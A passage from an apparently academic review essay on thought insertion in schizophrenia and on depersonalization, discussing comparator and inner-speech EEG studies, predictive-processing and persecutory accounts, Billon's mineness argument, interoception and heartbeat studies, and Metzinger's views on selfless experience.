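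Even an unconscious comparator does not explain why people accept unbidden thoughts as their own, although they did not predict them. It also does not explain why patients usually disown only some of their thoughts, often on a particular theme, when a broken comparator should presumably affect all of them.

The idea becomes more concrete when applied only to *inner speech*, silently talking to oneself. When people speak aloud, the brain sends commands to the tongue and lips and can predict the resulting sounds. If inner speech uses the same system while the mouth stays still, a fault in that system could make a silent sentence seem someone else's. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, report that a signal from the motor cortex precedes inner speech, as it does speech aloud. Hallucinated voices may be inner speech too. Dolcini (2025), in *Hallucinations at the interface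 of philosophy and the empirical sciences*, describes evidence that the speech muscles are active while people hear voices, and that using those muscles in ways that block silent speech tends to inhibit the voices.

### Silently saying "ba"

When people speak, their auditory cortex responds less to their own voice than to a recording of it. More than a dozen studies have found that this reduction is weaker in people with schizophrenia and in young people at high risk of it, according to Whitford and Ford. It is uncertain whether the reduction is weakest in those with the worst hallucinations. *Corollary discharge dysfunction in auditory verbal hallucinations* (Sonnelid, Boden and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier findings as mixed.

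Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, looked for the same reduction when people speak silently to themselves. They tested 142 people in Sydney and Hong Kong. Each participant watched a line move across a screen and, when it reached a mark, silently said "ba" or "bi", imagining the mouth movements without making them. At the same moment, they heard one of the two syllables through headphones, each equally likely. In other blocks of trials they only listened.

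The researchers measured the *N1*, an electrical response that peaks roughly a tenth of a second after a sound and is larger for louder sounds. The table gives effect sizes comparing each group's N1 during inner speech with its N1 when only listening.

| Group | People | Heard the syllable they were silently saying | Heard the other syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 43 | Smaller response (0.38) | No clear difference (0.08) |
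| Patients not currently hearing voices | 44 | No clear difference (0.09) | Smaller response (0.43) |
| Patients currently hearing voices | 55 | Larger response (0.41) | No clear difference (0.18) |

In healthy people, silently saying a syllable dampened the response to that syllable but not clearly to the other one. The brain therefore seems to predict what inner speech would sound like, which at least partly explains what a comparator for thoughts could use.

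The patients' results are harder to reconcile with Frith's theory. If their brains had made no prediction, they should have responded to the matching syllable as if they were only listening. The patients who were not hearing voices responded this way, but those who were hearing voices responded more strongly than when they only listened, which a missing prediction doesn't explain. Whitford and colleagues suggest that in schizophrenia the brain boosts sounds that match inner speech, and that the boost is greatest in people who hear voices. However, they had expected the patients without voices to resemble the healthy group, so they reached this explanation after seeing the results. Patients with worse hallucinations showed slightly less dampening (a correlation of −0.22), but none of the N1 measures correlated significantly with delusions.

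In earlier experiments, Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon asked people to imagine the kind of remarks that voices make, such as "That was really stupid", while listening to sounds. The N1 fell in healthy people but did not change in patients. The patients might simply have paid less attention. Inattention is less likely to explain the newer results, because patients' responses did change during inner speech, but differently from healthy people's.

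Seeing a syllable before a sound is not enough to produce the effect, at least when the syllable gives no information about which sound will follow. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression* because the effect might come from expectation instead of inner speech. Someone about to say "ba" silently may expect to hear "ba", and the brain may respond less to expected sounds. The researchers showed 70 students a syllable before each sound and asked them to remember the syllable but not to say it. The students' brain response to a matching sound was no smaller than usual, and if anything slightly larger.

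It is uncertain how far any of this applies to thought insertion. The researchers grouped patients by whether they heard voices, not by whether they had inserted thoughts. They asked participants how well they had imagined the syllable, but not whether it felt like their own. The feedback in the study also came through headphones. Everyday inner speech produces no sound, so it remains unclear what the brain would compare with its prediction.

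Nobody knows whether inserted thoughts are inner speech, either. Langland-Hassan, in *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, notes that nobody has scanned patients to see whether their language areas are active when they report an inserted thought. It would be much easier to ask patients what language the thoughts are in, but the standard clinical interviews do not include this question. Inner speech probably couldn't account for every case. One person he quotes from an online forum had vivid images that seemed to be somebody else's memories, and the man who blamed a CIA agent reported scenes inserted into his dreams.

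### Errors that persist

The philosopher Oliver Lukitsch, in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), tries to defend Frith's idea by changing what a prediction is. On the older view, the brain issues a command and a separate system predicts the result. On Lukitsch's view, a form of *predictive processing*, the prediction is itself the command. Someone who begins a train of thought has a vague sense of where it is going, which gradually sharpens into a definite thought. This avoids the regress because the vague prediction turns into the thought instead of existing alongside it as a second copy.

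He also argues that people get a feeling of agency from running into errors and overcoming them, not from predicting everything correctly. He suggests that a driver constantly correcting for a slippery road in heavy rain has a stronger sense of agency than on a clear, empty motorway. Similarly, a tune that pops into your head is an error at first, but your thinking soon absorbs it. A thought seems alien only if the error persists.

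Lukitsch draws on earlier work by Fletcher and Frith to explain why an error might persist. In this account, the brain gives too much weight to an error signal it should have ignored, and so revises a correct prediction. This makes the next prediction worse and the next error larger, until the patient forms a delusional belief to account for it. Since this can happen to some predictions and not others, the theory allows for patients who disown only a few of their thoughts.

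*Thought Insertion as a Self-Disturbance* (2016) describes a case that suggests what an unabsorbed thought might be like. A man with schizophrenia would have the thought of buying bananas when he had not been thinking about the supermarket. It seemed to him that someone else was in the shop, thinking it. He said he was disturbed by "the constant interruption of my thinking", not by the content of the thought.

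If Lukitsch is right, how long an error lasts should matter more than how surprising the thought is. Researchers could test this by comparing brain activity after inserted thoughts with activity after thoughts that surprised patients but still felt like their own. They could not use the N1 for this test because it ends within a fraction of a second. So far his case is mostly conceptual, and he knows of no study that has found a common neural basis for the sense of agency in thought and in movement.

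Obsessional thoughts are a problem for him because they look very much like errors that never go away, yet people accept them as their own. He could reply that people come to expect these thoughts, so they stop being errors. But a patient who experiences thoughts as coming from the same man every day would presumably come to expect those too.

### Perceiving a thought instead of thinking it

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, in *Thought Insertion Clarified*, doubt that a missing sense of agency can explain the symptom. They distinguish the activity of thinking from the content of a thought. They suggest that a patient who reports Chris's thoughts coming into their mind experiences only the content, the words "Kill God", and not Chris's thinking. The patient receives this content in something like the way people hear a remark or read a line of print. As in perception, the content seems to be there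 already and to come from somewhere else, but it still resembles a thought because it has no sound or shape.

On this account, patients own their experience of the thought, but the thought itself seems no more a part of their mind than a chair they are looking at. If so, thought insertion isn't a case of ownership without agency. Patients are still subjects directed at something, but the kind of relation has changed, because they seem to perceive a content that people normally think.

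Much of the evidence comes from people who hear voices. In one survey, 38 per cent of them heard voices only inside the head, and in another 71 per cent did. In an online questionnaire by Ratcliffe, Wilkinson and their colleagues, one person said that the voices were "like thoughts, only they are not my own". Another placed the experience "at some kind of border between thinking and hearing". The researchers conclude that soundless voices and inserted thoughts are the same experience described in two ways.

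Thought insertion and hearing voices may look like two separate symptoms partly because of how clinicians label them. *From Computation to the First-Person*, a 2019 review, observes that clinicians typically record soundless voices as thought insertion, and that such labels may make an ambiguous experience look more definite than it is. But *Voices and Thoughts in Psychosis* (2015) points out that anyone who thinks the two are one experience has to explain why different people describe it so differently.

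If the claim is right, patients with soundless voices and patients with inserted thoughts should give much the same answers to the same detailed questions. The questionnaire cannot show whether they do, because it covered voices and voice-like experiences and was not used to compare these two groups.

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson also suggest a cause, at least for some patients. Thoughts often take a moment to form. A traveller may feel that something is wrong, then that they have forgotten something, and only then realise that their passport is at home. Someone who dreads thinking that they are worthless may feel the thought coming and recoil from it, so that by the time it has formed it seems like a threat from outside. This almost reverses Frith's explanation, because the patient does anticipate the thought, but anxiously.

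Some evidence suggests that people are especially anxious just before they hear a voice. Researchers could next test whether the same is true of inserted thoughts. But Ratcliffe and Wilkinson don't claim that anxiety explains every case, and it can't, since few people would dread the thought of buying bananas.

Patients might instead feel too little. Bodily feelings normally make some things matter more to a person than others, which helps connect the person's thoughts with their situation and concerns. If these feelings weakened, people might lose their sense of connection to their thoughts, bodies and surroundings. This would explain why some people with schizophrenia also feel estranged from their bodies.

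It also predicts that therapies aimed at the body would reduce thought insertion. This is only a suggestion so far, and a fair test would have to count inserted thoughts specifically, because a therapy might help people with schizophrenia in other ways. Recording patients' heart rates could help distinguish the two ideas. Anxious anticipation should raise the heart rate just before an inserted thought, whereas weakened feeling gives no reason to expect a rise. However, a general loss of feeling does not explain why patients disown only some of their thoughts.

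### Where the other person comes from

The explanations so far barely address why the thought should seem to belong to someone in particular. López-Silva discusses two answers in *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion* (2024). According to *endorsement* accounts, the other agent is present in the experience from the start, and the patient simply believes what they have experienced. According to *explanationist* accounts, the patient has a strange thought and brings in the other agent to explain it.

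Endorsement accounts explain why many patients are so certain. On these accounts, patients do not have to work out that a thought is someone else's, just as people who see rain do not have to work out that it is raining. Endorsement accounts also predict that a patient should be aware of another agent from the first inserted thought, while explanationist accounts predict a period in which the thought seems foreign but has no obvious source.

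Several patients' reports fit the second prediction better. The woman who had alien thoughts about death could not say whose they were. One forum user whom Langland-Hassan quotes listed possible sources including ET, a chip, God, quantum physics and past lives. It is hard to see how anyone could directly experience a thought as coming from quantum physics.

But the changes in patients' experience can go well beyond one puzzling thought. López-Silva describes a person who, in the months before an episode of thought insertion, sometimes felt briefly that they did not exist and had to touch a coffee table to make sure it was real. Another patient felt the alien thoughts physically enter his head and could point to the place. López-Silva looks for a position between the two accounts. Patients may experience the thought as coming from outside but still have to work out who sent it. To check this,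 researchers would have to interview patients very soon after their first inserted thought, because the short remarks that philosophers usually quote don't show how long the patient took to decide who was responsible.

### Thought insertion as persecution

Langland-Hassan once defended a comparator account, but now doubts that inserted thoughts have any special feature in common. Many theories say that patients have a strange experience and, because of a fault in reasoning, fail to reject a bizarre explanation of it. He thinks this combination is hard to defend. If the fault affected all reasoning, patients should have delusions about many different things. If it affected only reasoning about their own minds, it could produce the delusion by itself, and the strange experience would not be needed to explain it.

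He proposes that thought insertion is usually a *persecutory delusion*, a belief that others intend to harm the person who holds it. People with such delusions often think that someone has tapped their phone or is following them, and having someone else's thoughts in their head would be an even deeper invasion. Many of the forum posts he collected fit this description. One person blamed the government and aliens, who "enjoy controlling me". However, people who ask for help on a forum are probably those most distressed by the symptom. The man with the bananas did not describe a threat, and Jaspers's patient welcomed his inserted thoughts as a gift.

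Surveys of symptoms also seem to count against the proposal. Patients with thought insertion tend to have delusions of control too, as Frith would expect, but thought insertion does not cluster with persecutory delusions. In one study, the correlation between paranoid delusions and a group of bizarre delusions that included thought insertion was only 0.13. Langland-Hassan replies that the rating scales list the symptoms separately, so a clinician who hears about aliens inserting cruel thoughts may record only thought insertion.

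He also cites a study that followed 411 patients with delusions over five years. The themes of their delusions were as likely to change as to stay the same, and many patients without persecutory delusions at first had them later. He infers that delusions with different themes do not differ deeply in their causes. The study is some evidence for this, but one patient can have two symptoms at different times for different reasons. The point about rating scales is stronger, and researchers could check it by having clinicians score the same interviews for both symptoms.

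Unlike the others, his proposal predicts that treatments for persecutory delusions should work for thought insertion. He accepts that the proposal's value depends largely on whether they do. A successful trial would still leave some doubt, because a therapy might make patients less afraid of their inserted thoughts without changing how those thoughts feel.

Humpston and Broome, in *Delusional Beliefs and Thought Insertion*, think the altered experience comes before the delusion. On their account, patients usually start with a disorienting question, "are these thoughts mine?", and a delusion may develop later as an answer. They suggest that repeated inserted thoughts could lead to persecutory delusions, rather than the reverse. They report that no one has systematically compared the two symptoms or studied whether one leads to the other. Following patients from their first symptoms would show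 which usually appears first.

### Does the thought occur at all?

Patel questions an assumption that all these accounts share, that a patient who reports the thought "Kill God" has had that thought. The patient also says that Chris inserted it, and everyone agrees that he did not, so the patient's report isn't enough to show that there was a thought. Patel argues that the patient may be having something like a waking dream, in which they simulate having another person's thought put into their head. Someone who dreams of running a mile has not run a mile, and in the same way the patient may not have had the thought. The report would then be true as a description of the episode, just as "I flew" can be true as a description of a dream.

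If this is right, the thought "Kill God" need not have played any part in causing the episode, and a quite different thought, such as "This is stressful", might have set it off. Looking for a fault in how the patient's brain handled "Kill God" would then be a mistake. We also couldn't learn from thought insertion whether people can lose ownership of a thought, because there would be no thought for them to own or disown.

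But the comparison with running is less helpful than it looks. Dreaming of running is not running, because the dreamer's legs stay still. It is much harder to say what a vivid simulation of thinking "Kill God" lacks that really thinking it has. Patel gives the example of a novelist who imagines plotting her husband's murder so vividly that she wonders whether she was really plotting it. She was not, because she had no intention of killing him. But she did have thoughts about killing him, and an inserted thought often seems to be no more than some words or an idea passing through the patient's mind.

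This account is also the hardest to test. Patel points out that activity in the brain's language areas would fit either thinking a sentence or simulating thinking it. The account's main prediction is that the content of an inserted thought should have no reliable connection with the content of the thought that caused the episode. To check that, researchers would need to identify what a patient was thinking at the moment the episode began, without relying on the patient's report. The experiments on inner speech are far from this, since they detect the difference between "ba" and "bi" only by averaging over dozens of trials in which people say the syllable on cue.

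## Depersonalization: when everything feels less one's own

Patients with thought insertion usually disown only some of their thoughts, whereas people with depersonalization can come to feel that almost anything they do or experience is less their own. One patient with depersonalization could look at a hand or a foot and "not feel like they are mine". When writing, the patient felt that "my hand is just writing, but I'm not telling it to". The patient described the experience as almost like having died, except that "no one has thought to tell me".

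Billon, in *What Is It Like to Lack Mineness?*, quotes this patient and sorts such complaints into four groups. The first is about mental states. A patient of the French psychologist Pierre Janet, when pinched, described "a pain that did not reach the soul", and others say that their emotions or memories seem to be another person's. The second is about the body, parts of which feel foreign or missing. The third is about actions ("It is not me who acts, I see myself acting"). In the fourth, which covers the most severe cases, patients feel that they are dead or do not exist.

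Many patients also have *derealization*, in which their surroundings seem unreal, foggy or dreamlike. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (2026) quotes a person who said that music usually moved them but now "might as well be someone mincing potatoes".

### Diagnosis and measurement

Doctors diagnose depersonalization-derealization disorder when either experience persists or keeps returning, causes distress or impairment, and isn't better explained by drugs, a medical condition or another mental disorder. Patients must also still be able to tell what is real. *A Case of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (Onochie and Verghese, 2025) describes an 18-year-old student whose surroundings had often felt unreal for two years, especially when she was very happy or under stress, though she never believed they were unreal.

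The disorder affects 1 to 2 per cent of people, according to *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences* (Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues, 2024), and patients wait 7 to 12 years on average for a correct diagnosis. Brief episodes are much more common. Almost half of college students report having had one, and tiredness, lack of sleep or recreational drugs can trigger one.

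The standard measure is the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale, a questionnaire with 29 items such as "Parts of my body feel as if they didn't belong to me". People rate how often they have had each experience in the past six months and how long it lasted, for a total between 0 and 290. The items fall into four clusters: strange bodily experiences, emotional numbness, memories that lack a personal quality, and alienation from one's surroundings. Two people with the same total can therefore have different symptoms. One may feel emotionally numb but still feel that their body is their own, while the other feels disembodied but still cries at films.

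One person's scores can also change a great deal. In *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder (CBT-f-DDD)*, a 2025 trial with 30 patients, scores fell by an average of 16.9 points among those who had therapy, with a standard deviation of 43.6. Only 63 per cent of the patients completed the final assessment, and the trial was designed to test whether a larger one would be feasible, not whether the therapy works.

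### Knowing one thing and feeling another

Ciaunica and colleagues quote a person who said of episodes of depersonalization, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control". Here the judgement of agency is very clearly separate from the sense of agency, because the patient reports both and they conflict. In a delusion of control, the patient's judgement agrees with the strange feeling, so it is hard to tell how much of the report comes from each.

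The second main difference from thought insertion, besides how much of the person's experience changes, is that patients with depersonalization typically say it is *as if* their thoughts were not theirs. Billon notes that this phrase has two possible meanings. A patient may mean that the thought really seems to be someone else's, although they know it isn't, or that "someone else's" is only the nearest description of an experience that is hard to put into words. When Janet's patient said that the surface of his skin was miles away from his brain, he was presumably using a metaphor. To draw conclusions about ownership from these reports, one has to assume that at least some of them have the first meaning.

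### Billon's argument for a missing quality

Billon thinks all four groups of complaints have the same explanation. Ordinary experiences have a quality of mineness, and in depersonalization this quality is weak or absent.

He first argues that patients' awareness of themselves has changed. They say that it has, and since they are rational, have no delusions and have no motive to lie, the best explanation is that they are right. He then argues that a loss of mineness best explains the change, because this one loss would produce every kind of complaint. A pain without mineness would seem to be somebody else's, or hardly a pain at all. If the intention that guides a movement lacked mineness, the movement would seem to happen by itself. If nearly all of a person's experiences lost most of their mineness, the person might feel that they did not exist.

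Some patients say that their pain feels "as if it were somebody else's pain". The popular agency reading of thought insertion can't account for this. Philosophers can say that an inserted thought feels foreign because the patient has no sense of having produced it or does not endorse it. But when somebody pinches you, the pain is obviously yours, even though you have no sense of having produced it and don't endorse it as a belief.

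This is the best evidence so far that people can lose a sense of ownership that does not depend on agency. Billon goes further and argues that patients lose the sense of agency because they no longer feel that their intentions are theirs.

The patient in pain has lost only personal ownership, however, since the pain still appears to nobody else. Albahari gave depersonalization as a real example of this loss, and patients' reports support her. Patients are less like her unattached arahant, because they are often desperate to get their feelings back. One complained, "If only I could have a genuine fear". Someone who wants so badly to feel their own fear still seems to identify with the person who would feel it.

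Billon leans towards the view that mineness and for-me-ness are the same, although he does not rely on it here. If they were the same, a pain that had lost its mineness should no longer be given to the patient in a special way, yet it plainly still is. One possible answer he gives is that the experience itself may be fainter. He mentions some evidence, which he considers limited, that depersonalized states are less conscious as well as less the patient's own. This would bring them closer to inserted thoughts as he explains them.

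A different objection goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that even if some things feel strange to us, it doesn't follow that everything else gives us a feeling of familiarity. Similarly, depersonalization may add a feeling of foreignness without removing anything. Two early twentieth-century psychologists held this view. Billon replies that patients describe a loss. One said, "There was literally no more experience of 'me' at all." This favours his view, but people can easily describe an added feeling as a loss. Someone with a bad cold who says that food has lost its taste has lost a sensation that used to accompany every meal, but someone with nausea may say that food has lost its appeal without having lost any such sensation.

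Since the reports suggest that depersonalization can affect every kind of conscious state, Billon infers that every kind normally has mineness, in healthy people too. If the objection is right and patients have an extra feeling rather than a lack of mineness, this inference fails.

### Three challenges to theories of bodily ownership

Most theories explain why a hand feels like one's own in terms of some ability, such as sensing the hand's position, moving it, or caring about what happens to it. In *Depersonalization and the sense of bodily ownership*, Billon argues that depersonalization is a problem for all of these theories, and he presents three challenges, each based on a feature of the condition.

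The *centrality challenge* starts from the fact that patients with depersonalization lose the sense of owning their bodies along with the sense of owning their thoughts, the sense of agency, and their awareness of themselves as an "I". A theory about maps of the body in the brain might explain why a hand feels foreign, but it doesn't explain why a memory does.

According to the *dissociation challenge*, patients are psychologically very similar to everyone else apart from their symptoms. If owning a hand consisted in being able to sense and use it in certain ways, people who feel that their hands are foreign should be bad at sensing and using them. But Billon cites studies in which patients' senses, movements, reasoning and perception of their own heartbeats were normal or nearly normal.

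A theorist might answer that the relevant difference is in how patients experience their emotions or bodies, not in what they can do. The *grounding challenge* is a reply to this answer. One patient said, "I only feel anger from the outside, by its physiological reactions". This experience of anger is certainly abnormal, but the abnormality seems to be that it lacks mineness, so using it to explain the lack of mineness would be circular.

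Billon concludes that mineness is psychologically primitive, meaning that no other psychological feature explains it. He thinks an explanation will have to come directly from the workings of the brain.

The first challenge depends on depersonalization being a single condition with a single cause. The four clusters of symptoms in the Cambridge scale don't refute this, since one cause can have several effects. Derealization is harder to explain this way. A street was never mine in the way my hand is, so it isn't clear why a loss of mineness should make the street seem unreal. In *The Sense of Existence*, Billon (2023) uses depersonalization to investigate why objects normally seem real to us. If mineness and this sense of reality are different, many patients have lost two things, and Billon's preference for a unified explanation should lead him to look for something that underlies both.

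The grounding challenge shows only that the reports are compatible with emotion depending on mineness, and they are equally compatible with mineness depending on emotion. To find out which comes first, researchers would need to observe people at the start of an episode, when one might change before the other. The dissociation challenge is the easiest to test, because it depends on whether patients' abilities and bodily responses are normal.

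### Blunted emotion

One rival explanation is that experiences feel like our own largely because they matter to us. When an overwhelming threat cannot be escaped, strong fear may do more harm than good, and the brain may dampen emotion to keep the person calm. The psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios proposed that depersonalization is a built-in defence of this kind, and that it becomes a disorder when the dampening persists after the danger has passed.

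This fits the way depersonalization often begins. People in car crashes and other accidents report brief episodes of it, and trauma can set off the lasting form. Billon mentions a survey of 75 students who had been through traumatic events. Those who had felt depersonalized at the time had fewer psychological problems afterwards. This doesn't show that depersonalization protected them, since they may have differed from the other students to begin with.

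If the explanation is right, patients' bodies should react less to emotional material. Researchers can measure these reactions through *skin conductance*, which rises when the sweat glands become more active. Early studies found that patients with depersonalization reacted less than patients with anxiety disorders. But anxious people tend to react strongly, so the comparison could make a normal reaction look weak.

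Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, used a better comparison. They played emotional sounds to 22 patients with depersonalization and to 15 other patients who were just as depressed and anxious. They concluded that in the depersonalization group, bodily reactions had become disconnected from the patients' evaluation of the sounds, which is different from a general dampening. This is close to the description given by the patient who felt anger "from the outside", whose body was evidently reacting.

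*Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli* (Owens, David and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments with 14 people with depersonalization disorder and 16 healthy people. Those with the disorder had unusual heart and blood-pressure responses to both physical and emotional challenges. The unusual responses to purely physical challenges suggest that the problem is not limited to emotion.

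Patients are also very anxious. In one group of 24, anxiety was higher than in healthy people by an effect size of 3.51, where 0.8 already counts as large. Defenders of the emotional account therefore have to claim that patients have emotions which somehow fail to move them, not simply that they have too little emotion. That claim is very close to saying that the emotions lack mineness.

### Signals from the heart

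The other main explanation is about signals from inside the body. Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson (2022), in *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, base their version on predictive coding. On this type of theory, the brain constantly predicts signals from the heart, lungs and gut, and good predictions give people a stable background feeling of being present in their bodies. If the predictions are poor, the person feels detached. This resembles the comparator explanation of delusions of control, except that the brain predicts the state of the body instead of the results of actions.

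The group of 24 patients with such high anxiety took part in the main test of whether patients sense their bodies normally. The study, *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy* (2014), compared them with 26 healthy people on two tasks. In one, participants counted their heartbeats without taking their pulse. The usual score is

accuracy = 1 − |actual beats − counted beats| ÷ actual beats

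so someone who counts 45 beats when the heart has beaten 60 times scores 0.75. In the other task, participants judged whether signals coincided with their heartbeats.

The patients reported far more bodily strangeness than the healthy people (an effect size of 2.65), but they did equally well on both tasks. Billon relies most on this result. A questionnaire about which parts of the body participants could feel included some that nobody can feel, such as the left heart valve, and patients claimed to feel these more often. They may pay so much attention to their bodies that they find sensations everywhere, or they may be more willing to agree with unusual statements. The second possibility would be a problem for every study that relies on questionnaires.

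*How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?* (2014) found the opposite result in one patient, who was worse than healthy people at detecting his heartbeat. Regions of his brain were also less strongly connected than theirs, but only when he was attending to his body. The larger study should carry more weight than this single case. Still, counting heartbeats is an imperfect test, because people who know roughly how fast their heart beats can score well by estimating how much time has passed.

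Each heartbeat produces a small electrical response in the brain, which researchers can detect by averaging recordings over many beats, without relying on what people say about their hearts. Schulz, Köster and Beutel (2015), in *Altered patterns of heartbeat-evoked potentials in depersonalization/derealization disorder*, measured this response in 23 patients and 24 healthy people. The overall size of the response was the same in both groups. The response grew when healthy people paid attention to their heartbeat, but not when patients did.

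The same team then looked for a difference lower in the nervous system. How strongly people startle at a loud noise depends partly on when in the heartbeat the noise comes, because pressure sensors in the arteries send signals to the brainstem with each beat. Schulz, Matthey and Vögele (2016), in *Cardiac modulation of startle is altered in depersonalization-/derealization disorder*, found that this timing effect was abnormal in patients. They suggest that patients process signals from the heart differently as early as the brainstem.

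These results may not be specific to depersonalization, even though they look like good evidence for the bodily account. *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness*, a 2025 review, describes a smaller brain response to heartbeats in people with depression and a changed response in people with social anxiety. *I sync, therefore I am* (2026) adds that the response is larger in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who fully accept their unwanted thoughts as their own. Since patients with depersonalization are often also depressed and anxious, comparing them with healthy people cannot show which condition is responsible. Researchers would need to compare them with people who are equally depressed but feel no detachment, as Michal and colleagues did in a study using emotional sounds.

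Even a specific difference would not necessarily refute Billon's view. He denies that a *psychological* ability explains mineness and expects the explanation to come from the brain. A change in how the brainstem processes heartbeats could therefore fit his view if it did not affect how well people perceive them. But this makes his view hard to test, because normal results support it directly and he can describe abnormal ones as neurophysiology.

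### Illusions of the body and the look of the world

In the *rubber hand illusion*, a participant sees a rubber hand while their own hand is hidden behind a screen. An experimenter strokes both hands at the same time, and many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The full-body version works the same way, except that the participant watches an experimenter stroke an avatar's back while they feel strokes on their own back.

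*Top-Down Influence Leads to a Reduced Sense of Body Ownership* (2022) reports that people with depersonalization tendencies feel less body ownership during the full-body illusion. The study attributes this to "top-down" influences, such as beliefs and expectations, rather than to the timing of sight and touch. If so, these people may combine their sensations normally and still feel less ownership, as Billon would predict. However, the participants had tendencies rather than a diagnosed disorder. In *I can't tell whether it's my hand*, a small pilot study, Rabellino, Harricharan and colleagues (2016) tried the rubber hand illusion with people who had trauma-related disorders, but trauma can disturb people's relation to their bodies in several ways besides depersonalization.

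Researchers have also tested whether the world looks different during depersonalization. *Lifting the veil* (2025) describes two online experiments with photographs of everyday scenes. In the first, 200 people rated how real the pictures looked compared with their everyday experience. In the second, 125 people adjusted the contrast or colour of the pictures to match that experience. Neither result depended on how depersonalized the participants currently felt, and the statistical analysis strongly supported there being no effect. As with the heartbeat result, people report a great change but perform as usual. However, the second experiment could miss a real change in how things look. If everything looks faded to someone, the picture on the screen will too, so they can match it to their everyday experience without adjusting it any differently from other people.

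### Two tests of the sense of agency

Many patients say they feel like robots, so one would expect them to do badly on tests of agency. Ciaunica and colleagues tested this with French speakers recruited online, 46 of whom scored above 50 on the Cambridge scale and 47 below 20. Participants pressed a key and heard a tone between 100 and 900 milliseconds later. They estimated the delay and rated their sense of agency on a nine-point scale. In other trials, they estimated the delay between two tones, which provided a baseline for measuring intentional binding.

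The groups did not differ overall on either measure. Average binding was 10.4 milliseconds in the high-scoring group and 7.6 in the low-scoring group, a trivial difference given standard deviations of well over 100. The high scorers' ratings of agency fell more steadily as the delay increased. They also misjudged the time between two tones slightly more, but not the time between their own keypress and a tone. Ciaunica and colleagues take this as a hint that moving may help people with depersonalization, which would fit with patients' reports that contact with other people keeps them connected to the world.

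They also conclude that feeling and binding are not linked in people with high scores. The evidence is thin. The correlation between the two measures was 0.25 in the low-scoring group and 0.15 in the high-scoring group, and neither was statistically significant. The groups were also poorly matched, since 41 of 46 high scorers were women, compared with 22 of 47 low scorers, and the high scorers were seven years younger on average.

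Bregman-Hai and Soffer-Dudek (2026), in *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, tried to produce the feeling of detachment to see whether it changes the sense of agency. They had students look at their own faces in a mirror for seven minutes in a dimly lit room. Two years later, one student recalled that her face had become too distorted to recognise and that an uncanny feeling had stayed with her for hours. In the second of two studies, 199 students did one of four things and then judged when they had pressed a key that produced a tone. The table shows how far these judgements shifted towards the tone.

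| Activity beforehand | Students | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an article about the history of Christian art | 50 | 133 ms |
| Watching a video of natural scenery | 53 | 101 ms |
| Looking in the mirror | 48 | 69 ms |
| Looking in the mirror after a hint that they might see illusions | 48 | 83 ms |

Bregman-Hai and Soffer-Dudek conclude that dissociation reduces the sense of agency, but their statistics support this only weakly. The group averages were in the order they expected, and the readers differed significantly from the other three groups combined (p = 0.022), but the mirror groups did not differ significantly from the students who watched the video. The difference between the readers and the rest was no longer significant (p = 0.088) when the researchers adjusted for how accurately each student judged the time of a keypress without a tone. Students' own ratings of agency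 fell after mirror-gazing only among those prone to dissociation, whose ratings also fell after reading.

So experiments have so far found little evidence of patients' most familiar complaint about agency. One reason may be that neither study tested people with the disorder. Another may be that the tasks are mostly about whether a keypress caused a tone. Someone with depersonalization can be quite sure that it did, but the pressing itself feels wrong to them, as if it were going on without them.

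### Is anyone there in complete depersonalization?

Metzinger writes that in complete depersonalization, the first-person perspective dissolves and conscious experience continues without belonging to anyone. He predicts the same for any conscious system whose model of the intentionality relation collapses. In his summary of *Being No One*, the simplest experience of this type would be of a unified world, present now, with no point of view. He calls this "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness".

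Ordinary patients are not in this state. They say "I feel unreal", and many describe watching themselves from a distance. In Metzinger's terms, they still represent a subject directed at an object but, unusually, their body, feelings and actions are now represented as part of the object. One patient looked at his hands as they wrote and remarked, "They are still interested in some things." Patients' memories also tend to have a point of view, although it is often outside the body, as if someone else had watched the event.

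*Self, Me, or I?* (2025) describes a similar pattern. It divides selfhood into three aspects and reports that in depersonalization the bodily and emotional self is weaker, as is the self that reflects and tells its own story, while the self as witness is stronger. On this evidence, depersonalization is almost the opposite of losing the first-person perspective, because patients cannot stop observing.

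Metzinger could reply that these patients do not have complete depersonalization. But the diagnostic code he gives for the complete form is the code for depersonalization disorder, and the more extreme reports are difficult to interpret. A patient who said "I doubted of my own existence" was still someone doubting. Another asked, "Am I thinking?" and could find nothing to prove it. Some patients would rather not say "I" at all. Billon's explanation is that "I" refers to whoever owns the thought, so people who don't feel they own their thoughts don't feel entitled to the word. This would explain their reluctance without supposing that they had lost their point of view.

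Another problem, which Metzinger acknowledges, is that anyone who reports having been in a selfless state claims to remember, from their own life, an experience that nobody was having. He calls such reports self-contradictory and a very doubtful source of information. Nathan Dunne faced a version of this problem in his memoir of depersonalization, *When Nothing Feels Real*. A reviewer in Australian Book Review observed that Dunne writes about the absence of self as a self-absorbed "I".

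The contradiction may be less serious than Metzinger suggests. People can say "I was unconscious for an hour" without contradicting themselves, because "I" refers to the person speaking now, not to anything they were aware of at the time. Similarly, a brain could store an experience that had no self in it, which the person could later recall as part of their past. The real difficulty is that the memory would look the same if there had been a self and the brain had failed to record it. Asking people during the state wouldn't help much, since somebody who understands the question and answers "there is no me" is probably representing themselves as the one who was asked. Metzinger's theory allows for complete depersonalization without a first-person perspective, but patients' reports give little reason to think it occurs.

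### Could a person experience their self-model as a model?

Metzinger's second claim is that selfhood would vanish if the self-model became fully opaque, so that people experienced it as a representation. Depersonalization seems like a natural test of this, because patients say they seem unreal to themselves.

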